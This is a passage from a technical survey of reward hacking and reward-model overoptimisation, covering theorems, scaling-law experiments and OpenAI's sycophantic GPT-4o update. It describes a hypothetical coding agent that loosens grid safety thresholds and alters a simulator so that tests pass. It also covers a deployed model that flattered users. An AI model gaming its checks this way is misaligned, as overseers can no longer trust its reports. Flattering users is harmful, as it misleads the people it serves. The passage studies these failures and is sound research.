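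They also tested whether reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 short texts from a language model with a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but was extremely improbable under the language model. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward, which is very little for a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the language model.

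This is reassuring about the models tested, but there were only two, both small by current standards. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The theorems that guarantee high true value further require the errors to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they are not in practice. Capping the proxy reward rules out this particular failure, but the harmful answer with a score of 1.5 shows that a capped reward can still fail.

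### A penalty that takes account of rare errors

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) obtained a more favourable result by starting from a base policy, such as typical human driving. They assumed that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on the states and actions this policy visits. They defined reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

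To see what the correlation guarantees, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them $\hat z$ and $z$. If their correlation is $c$, then

$$\hat z = c\,z + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;w,$$

where $w$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with $z$. A new policy $\pi$ can raise the average of $w$ only by changing how often it visits different states and actions. The increase is at most the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, which is the average squared relative change in those frequencies. Therefore

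$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] \;\geq\; \frac{1}{c}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat z] - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

With $c = 0.8$, the true reward must rise if the proxy rises by more than 0.6 times the square root of the divergence. For example, a proxy gain of 0.4 at a divergence of 0.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. At a divergence of 4, even a proxy gain of 1 does not guarantee that the true reward rises, because the lower bound on the true gain is −0.25.

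Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising the $\chi^2$ divergence between visit frequencies instead of the usual KL divergence between action probabilities. In the heavy-tailed example, as the agent's chosen errors grow from a thousand to a million, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but the $\chi^2$ divergence rises from about 100,000 to about 100 million. The $\chi^2$ divergence squares the ratio of new to old probabilities, so it is very large when an almost impossible answer becomes merely rare.

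The guarantee depends on how good the base policy and the estimate of $c$ are. A correlation measured on ordinary driving can be high even if the proxy is badly wrong about manoeuvres that drivers almost never make. The penalty protects against this by keeping the agent from making such manoeuvres often, even those that would be improvements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that optimising its repaired proxy cannot produce a policy worse than the reference policy.

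### Badly wrong rewards that pick the best action

A large error can also be harmless. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 20 and 18. The learner's class contains only rewards of the form $3\theta$ for the first action and $\theta$ for the second. Its best candidate is wrong by 8.5 on both actions, although their true rewards differ by only 2, but it still ranks the better action first.

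Data from the first action alone would give $\theta = 20/3 \approx 6.7$, and data from the second alone would give $\theta = 18$. Least squares on any mixture gives a value in between. Every such value is positive and so ranks the first action highest, which means the learner chooses correctly whatever data it collects. If the true rewards were 18 and 20 respectively, it would always choose wrongly, even though its best candidate's error would be only slightly larger, at 10.5.

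Banerjee and Gopalan proved a general test for linear classes with $d$ features. Some sets of $d$ actions determine a reward in the class exactly. If every reward determined this way ranks the truly best action first, so does the least-squares fit to any mixture of the data. Standard learning algorithms then have total regret that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Earlier worst-case results had shown that the same amount of misspecification can cause a constant loss in every round.

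The speed-only courier learner is outside this safe region because its preferred route depends on the mix of day and night data. But whether a problem lies in the safe region depends on the true rewards, so a learner cannot use the test to confirm that its own problem is safe.

### Catastrophe relative to two baselines

Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, so high regret may only mean a missed opportunity. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out to identify disastrous losses. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, with true rewards between −1 and 1. A designer fixes a proxy reward in advance, without knowing the details of the environment. A highly capable agent then learns the environment completely and maximises the proxy.

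Their definition uses two baselines:

- The contemporary value $V_0$ is the best average result of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing, but the world stays much as it was.
- The primordial value $\bar V$ is the best average result of fully optimising a reward that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

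Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and far below $V_0$. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two, and require $V^\dagger$ to be at least $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. In their account, the danger comes from the agent's competence, because an agent that acts at random is too inept to do much damage.

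One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is based on having few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick in advance.

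### How much information a safe proxy needs

The main theorem gives a minimum for the mutual information $I(R^*; \hat R)$, which measures how many bits the proxy contains about the true reward. If the agent's average performance is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(R^*; \hat R) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

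$\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. The number $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

A simple case shows the reason for the first factor. Suppose only a few outcomes are safe, and all outcomes are divided at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer does not know which. The agent will choose the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group. The KL factor is roughly the number of bits this takes for one group, and the bound multiplies it by the number of groups.

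For example, if $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the KL factor is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be attained with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

That is a lot of human feedback but not an impossible amount of data. In their coding example, Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes by assuming that one outcome takes terabytes to specify. But describing an outcome in full can take far more bits than identifying a safe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify a safe outcome, however long its full description is. The KL factor reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are so rare that finding one requires getting trillions of details right. This may be true of the real world, but the theorem does not prove it.

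### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Real reward models are meant to generalise from one case to another, so Marklund and colleagues extended the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same reward. In the bound, $p_{\text{att}}$ becomes the probability of attaining a group. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

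If each outcome in a group of 10 billion independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, at least one is attainable more than 99.99% of the time, and the minimum falls from 4 billion bits to about 4. "The lights stay on" is arguably such a group, since there are many ways to achieve it. Real groups probably lie between the two extremes, but nobody has measured where.

The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. If people could give feedback afterwards, the proxy would have to be right about only one group, which in the simple case again takes about 4 bits. For this reason, Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences continually, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did with their regularly updated proxies. The theorem applies to an agent that perfectly maximises a fixed objective. Most deployed systems stop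 training early and then run with frozen parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems behave like maximisers.

The second baseline has a further weakness. In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the same researchers called it problematic, because it relies on assumptions about what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They had used it in an early version of the earlier paper. The new definition compares performance with a baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$, which people get if nobody deploys the agent, and an orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$. The latter is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to the true reward and has the simplest possible description. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

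$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the paper's example of a city built in Minecraft, the orthogonal value might correspond to filling the world with random blocks. $\eta$ then measures how much of the benefit of past and future building the agent destroys. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline, but its $\eta$ is tiny.

### Limited optimisation can be safe and useful

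Marklund and colleagues also proved a favourable result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximises the proxy minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from this mixture. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some finite $\lambda$ let the agent do better on average than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others.

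The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple $k$ of the true reward plus independent noise. Under a very strong penalty, each policy's probability changes in proportion to its proxy score. The noise raises the scores of good and bad policies equally often, so its effects cancel on average, while the true part always raises the scores of better policies more. As $1/\lambda$ rises from zero, the average true reward therefore rises at a rate of $k$ times the variance in true reward among the starting policies. Under a weak penalty, the agent chooses policies with the highest scores, which are mostly due to noise when the proxy is noisy.

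The guaranteed gain can be very small. If half the starting policies are worth 0.4 and half 0.6, the variance is 0.01. With $k = 0.1$, raising $1/\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 gains about 0.0001. The theorem shows only that some suitable proxy exists. Even slight optimisation can lower the true reward if a proxy's errors systematically favour bad policies, as they might when human feedback contains a spurious feature.

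## Overoptimization measured in language models (2022–2026)

The theorems about maximising an almost correct reward do not show how much true reward language models lose in practice. Measuring this loss with people is expensive because each data point needs many new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model's scores in place of human judgements, and most later measurements follow their design.

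### A gold reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work with human comparisons. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which Gao and colleagues kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

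They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and for this they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-$n$ returned with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

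| Candidates | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as the search widens, but the gold score rises and falls. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

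### The price of best-of-n in KL divergence

To compare amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moves from the original policy. For best-of-$n$ there is a formula. Let $u$ be the share of the original policy's answers that a given answer beats on the proxy. Best-of-$n$ returns that answer only if it beats the other $n-1$ candidates, which multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

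$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For the best of 1,000, this is $6.91 - 1.00$, or about 5.9 nats, so a typical returned answer is about 370 times as likely as it was under the original policy. For the best of 60,000, it is 10.0 nats, so sixty times as much sampling adds only 4.1. The formula assumes that candidates never tie. A policy that repeats answers moves less far, and one that always gives the same answer doesn't move at all.

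### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and measured the gold score from its starting level. The average gold score followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The first sets how quickly the gold score rises at the start, and the second how soon it turns down.

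Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The second formula cannot be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

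Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, though it is still an empirical fit. When every proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, $\beta$ decreased smoothly as proxy size increased, so gold scores held up under more optimization against the larger proxies.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty's effect may depend on their training settings.

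Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same rise or fall in true reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the largest gain in reward that any method can achieve at a given divergence. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, this limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of about 5.9 nats, and its average gain of $3.24\sigma$ is close to the limit of $3.44\sigma$. In tests on summaries and on safety, best-of-$n$ also stayed close to the limit, while PPO and DPO fell well short. Divergence is therefore a fair measure of optimisation within one method but is poorly suited to comparing methods.

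### The same pattern without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They then measured how often each model's summary beat one from the data set, with GPT-4 as the judge in place of the gold model.

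As the penalty for leaving the reference policy weakened, the win rate rose and then fell. Under weak penalties, models often performed best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about as well as theirs, so these data don't distinguish the two shapes.

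Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons that omit most possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second answers, with each winning once. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that never gives the third answer can achieve this, and so can one that gives it 99% of the time. More comparisons between the first two answers would not determine the third answer's probability, so this is a failure of identifiability. The data would not determine a separate reward model's score for the third answer either, but DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy itself is left undetermined.

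In a small artificial task with one training comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the training data. In the summarisation experiments, accuracy at classifying comparisons was only weakly related to win rate among models of the same size.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If different reward models make different mistakes, outputs that exploit one model's mistakes should score poorly on the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies. All five proxies were trained from the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, and differed only in the random initialization of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

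Coste and colleagues combined the five scores $R_1, \dots, R_5$ in three ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

$$R(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(x,y) - \lambda\, \text{var}_i\, R_i(x,y).$$

In the main best-of-$n$ experiment, each proxy had 44 million parameters and $n$ went up to 12,500. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

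Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with reward models trained mostly on human comparisons. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. The 25 reward models of each size for a given task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when scoring 16 summaries, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different ones first more than half the time.

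Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs did better than those that mixed only fine-tuning runs. For the largest summarisation proxies, a much larger reward model scored the best-of-64 answers higher than the original policy's in 90% of cases with a pretraining ensemble. The figure was 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single proxy. But some faults persisted in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length under one reward and lost their numbers under another meant to encourage factual accuracy.

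The example below shows why no rule for combining scores can catch such faults. The first answer is good, and all five members score it correctly. One member badly overrates the second answer, and all five overrate the third.

| Answer | True reward | Scores of the five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One member errs | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
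| All members err | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The cautious rules reject the second answer, but every rule ranks the third one first. If member $i$ scores an answer as $R^* + b + e_i$, where $b$ is the shared error, $b$ cancels from every difference between members, so their disagreement contains no information about it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that, as an ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would get from the average of all possible members, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the ensemble's size. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble produces the biased policy more reliably.

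Ensembles of reward models reduce errors that vary by chance, such as those from noisy labels or a small sample. The members will share an error if their model class lacks the true reward, but they may also share one because they extrapolate in the same way from the same incomplete data. Their agreement alone isn't enough to distinguish these two causes.

### A ceiling from limited data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no formula for its effect as clean as the one for proxy size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a deliberately simple model to derive a formula for how much gain a given number of comparisons can support. In this model, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, each prompt admits a random share $p$ of all answers, and the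 learner has $M$ comparisons.

Those comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about any others. Even a learner that knew the exact rewards of these answers could do no better than pick the best one that suits the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Separately, a policy within $K$ nats of the starting policy can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together these give

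$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve a gain of this order, so the bound is not overly pessimistic. The bound holds whether the labels are always right or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In the simplest case, where the ceiling grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41%. The exact bound with $p = 1$ gives 38%. Another thousandfold increase, to a billion, would add only about 22%. The KL budget should also grow with $\log M$. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, while a larger one lets the policy keep optimizing when no reliable reward signal remains.

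The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons $M$, Aouad and colleagues took the highest average gold score that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 candidates. A linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this score when labels were noise-free. Linear fits in $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ were far worse.

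This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, and weaker evidence for the exact formula. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%, and many curves look straight over such a short range. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The fitted lines also have a free intercept, so measured gains need not rise by 41%, as they would in the simplest case. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ and an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights sampled answers. They did not train policies or use human labels.

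### Judges that write their verdicts

The proxies described so far output a number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that had learned from Reddit votes on stories. They then trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on creative writing, using a form of DPO in which the judge compares newly generated pairs of the policy's own stories.

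Raychev and colleagues found that, at every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test set more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak Elo, a rating computed from wins and losses, when trained with the judge that answered immediately. The average difference in peak was 126 points. Accuracy and policy quality also diverged during the training of a single reasoning judge, where a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

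These results are consistent with the theorems on average error, since the policy soon writes stories unlike those in the test set. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge also answers without reasoning, so its preferences may resemble those of the answer-at-once judges. When another language model judged a sample of 80 pairs, it preferred the stories from the answer-at-once judges in 42, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

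The gold score may also have been a poor guide by the end. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge rated this policy highly even though it was far from any obvious human standard of good fiction.

### Can limited data alone make the true reward fall?

In Aouad and colleagues' theory, which has no misspecification, the gold curve reaches a ceiling but does not fall. Their proxy is the expected reward of each answer given the data and a correct prior. For any policy, the expected true reward therefore equals the expected proxy reward, so optimising harder never does harm on average. Even so, a falling gold curve does not necessarily mean that the model class lacks the true reward.

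Real proxies have no such guarantee, because a network fitted by maximum likelihood does not lower its scores for answers poorly covered by its training data. Suppose true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy's score equals the true reward for 99% of answers, but for the other 1%, which are unlike anything in its data, the score also includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 3.

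- In the best of 10, there is usually no unfamiliar answer. The winner's true reward then averages about 1.5.
- In the best of 1,000, there are about ten unfamiliar answers. The highest score among them averages 4.9, compared with 3.2 for the best familiar answer, so an unfamiliar answer usually wins. An unfamiliar answer's expected true reward is only a tenth of its score, or about 0.5 here.

The true reward has fallen even though the proxy's model class may well contain the true reward function. Enough comparisons of the unfamiliar answers would remove the noise and prevent the fall. Normally distributed noise with constant variance would let the gold score keep rising, so Gao and colleagues inferred that most of the decline comes from answers unlike the training data. That inference is reasonable, but any of the three causes of error can make a proxy misjudge such answers.

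### Comparisons that would separate the causes

Each cause responds to a different change in the experiment.

| Change | Kept the same | What an improvement points to |
|---|---|---|
| More comparisons | Their source and the proxy's size | Too little data |
| Comparisons of the optimised policy's own answers | Their number and the proxy's size | Data that could not single out the truth |
| A larger proxy, once more data has stopped helping | The comparisons | A class that lacked the truth |

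The condition in the last row matters because a larger pretrained network usually learns more from the same comparisons and can also represent more. If a larger network does better with a fixed, modest amount of data, either advantage could explain the improvement. This ambiguity applies to Gao and colleagues' comparison of proxy sizes. They also found that beyond about 2,000 comparisons, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

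Too little training does not explain the high test loss on small data sets. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons left the loss at 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which is the same amount of training, lowered it to 0.655.

For the middle row, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula implies a result they did not test. Suppose developers collect new comparisons and retrain the proxy $k$ times, so that the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$.

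The most direct test of the effect of capacity would use a proxy with the same architecture and size as the gold model. Its class would contain the gold reward by construction, so any remaining loss would come from the data or from training. None of the gold-model experiments described here includes such a control. The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters and the gold model 6 billion in Gao and colleagues' work. The corresponding sizes were 1.3 and 7 billion in Coste and colleagues', 4 and 70 billion in Aouad and colleagues', and 14 and 32 billion in Raychev and colleagues'.

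Aouad and colleagues' data provide indirect evidence that, up to 300,000 comparisons, the amount of data limited their smallest proxy more than its size did. This proxy had less than 1% of the gold model's parameters. If its size had been the main limit, its gains should have flattened as comparisons accumulated, but they followed the $\sqrt{\log M}$ line throughout that range. A capacity gap could still lower the whole line or flatten it at some larger $M$.

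### Are large networks rich enough?

One view is that capacity no longer matters, because a large network can represent almost any assignment of scores to answers. The three-answer example suggests that the learner's difficulty is that too many reward functions fit the comparisons, rather than too few. On this view, the remedy is to collect more comparisons of the kinds of answers the policy is moving toward.

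Coste and colleagues assume the opposite, that human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture, and say that researchers make gold models larger than proxies to imitate this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also lists limited model capacity among the reasons a reward model keeps only part of what people want. Both are assumptions about people that an experiment cannot test when a network supplies the labels.

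But a class that can fit every comparison may still lack the true reward, as the speed-only courier learner showed. The reward function that training finds also matters as much as the ones a network could represent. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-parameter models relied on summary length much more than the larger models did, although all had the same data. In the creative-writing study, a 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter answer-at-once judge, the largest tested. Both results show that size matters in practice, but not whether this is because larger models have a richer class of reward functions or because they use the data better.

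A larger network does not correct errors in the behavioural model either. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model always chose the answer with the higher score. Bradley–Terry assigns that choice a probability below 1 for any finite difference in reward, so no network could have matched the labels exactly. This error seems mild, since Aouad and colleagues found similar growth with deterministic labels and with Bradley–Terry labels. With real people, the behavioural model can be wrong in more serious ways.

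The measurements therefore don't show how much of the loss comes from misspecification. More data and larger proxies both reduce overoptimisation, and limited data alone can explain both the ceiling and the fall. So the curves don't prove that neural reward classes exclude the true human reward, and they don't prove that the classes contain it either, because the gold model replaces the human reward, whose complexity is in question.

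### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed product has no gold model to check against. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

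OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025*, 2025, as reproduced on its user forum). OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to the news summary *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the way the update used these ratings weakened the influence of other reward models. OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem. Some testers found the model slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and the company released the update.

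A thumbs-up records a user's immediate reaction to an answer, and flattery can get one without helping the user. The mistake was in the behavioural model, which treated approval as a measure of benefit. More ratings of the same kind would have reinforced this error, and a larger reward model would have predicted the ratings better without making them a better measure of benefit. The trial also relied on users' immediate reactions, so it probably shared the error, much as the members of an ensemble do.

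The sycophantic GPT-4o update is less clear as a measurement of overoptimization. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update* reports that the release combined several changes and that the signal from user feedback "likely amplified" the sycophancy, so user ratings may explain only part of it.

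## Human comparisons that no reward score can reproduce (2023–2026)

Some sets of comparisons do not fit any reward function, so even a larger network cannot reproduce them. Suppose three annotators rank three answers. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and another C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that reproduced these majorities would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible, even though each annotator's ranking fits a reward function on its own. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, a Bradley–Terry learner gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance of each majority preference when the actual rate is 67%.

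### Annotators who differ in ways the learner cannot see

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, or a fact only they could see. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes against the others.

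The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a free score $r(a)$ for every answer $a$. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, the likelihood is highest when

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) \quad \text{for every } a,$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $c$. The fit therefore reproduces each answer's total wins, but not necessarily its wins against a particular rival. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answers with the most actual wins get the highest scores.

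Total wins can be a poor guide to average utility, the mean of the annotators' own rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Suppose this information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units but loses 80% of comparisons, so the learned reward is higher for answers that leave it out.

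The fitted reward can also rank options differently from average utility, even when the majority preference in every comparison matches average utility. In the next example, 60% of annotators have the utilities in the second column and 40% have those in the third.

| Answer | Utility for 60% | Utility for 40% | Average utility | Average share of wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
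| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers answer A to each of the others, and A has by far the highest average utility. The fit still ranks B first, because B beats C every time while A beats C only 60% of the time. Without C in the data, the fit would rank A first.

As in other elections under the Borda count, annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would fall to 40% and A would come first.

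Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. If the majority in the table valued A at 1.1 instead of 10, every annotator would make the same choices, but A's average utility would be 0.66, below B's. The ranking is not identifiable because the comparisons contain no information about how strongly the majority prefers A.

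Hidden context can be harmless, as when it adds independent noise with the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution to every answer's utility. The learned ranking then matches average utility. Average utility is also a debatable target. The Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities, which hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

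### When a reward score exists

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give a condition for Bradley–Terry to represent a set of comparisons exactly. There must be a positive function $h$ such that the odds that $y$ beats $y'$ equal $h(y)/h(y')$ for every pair that annotators compared. The reward is then $\log h$.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states an equivalent test. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that A beats B. A reward exists exactly when the log-odds around every cycle of compared answers add up to zero, for example

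$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0.$$

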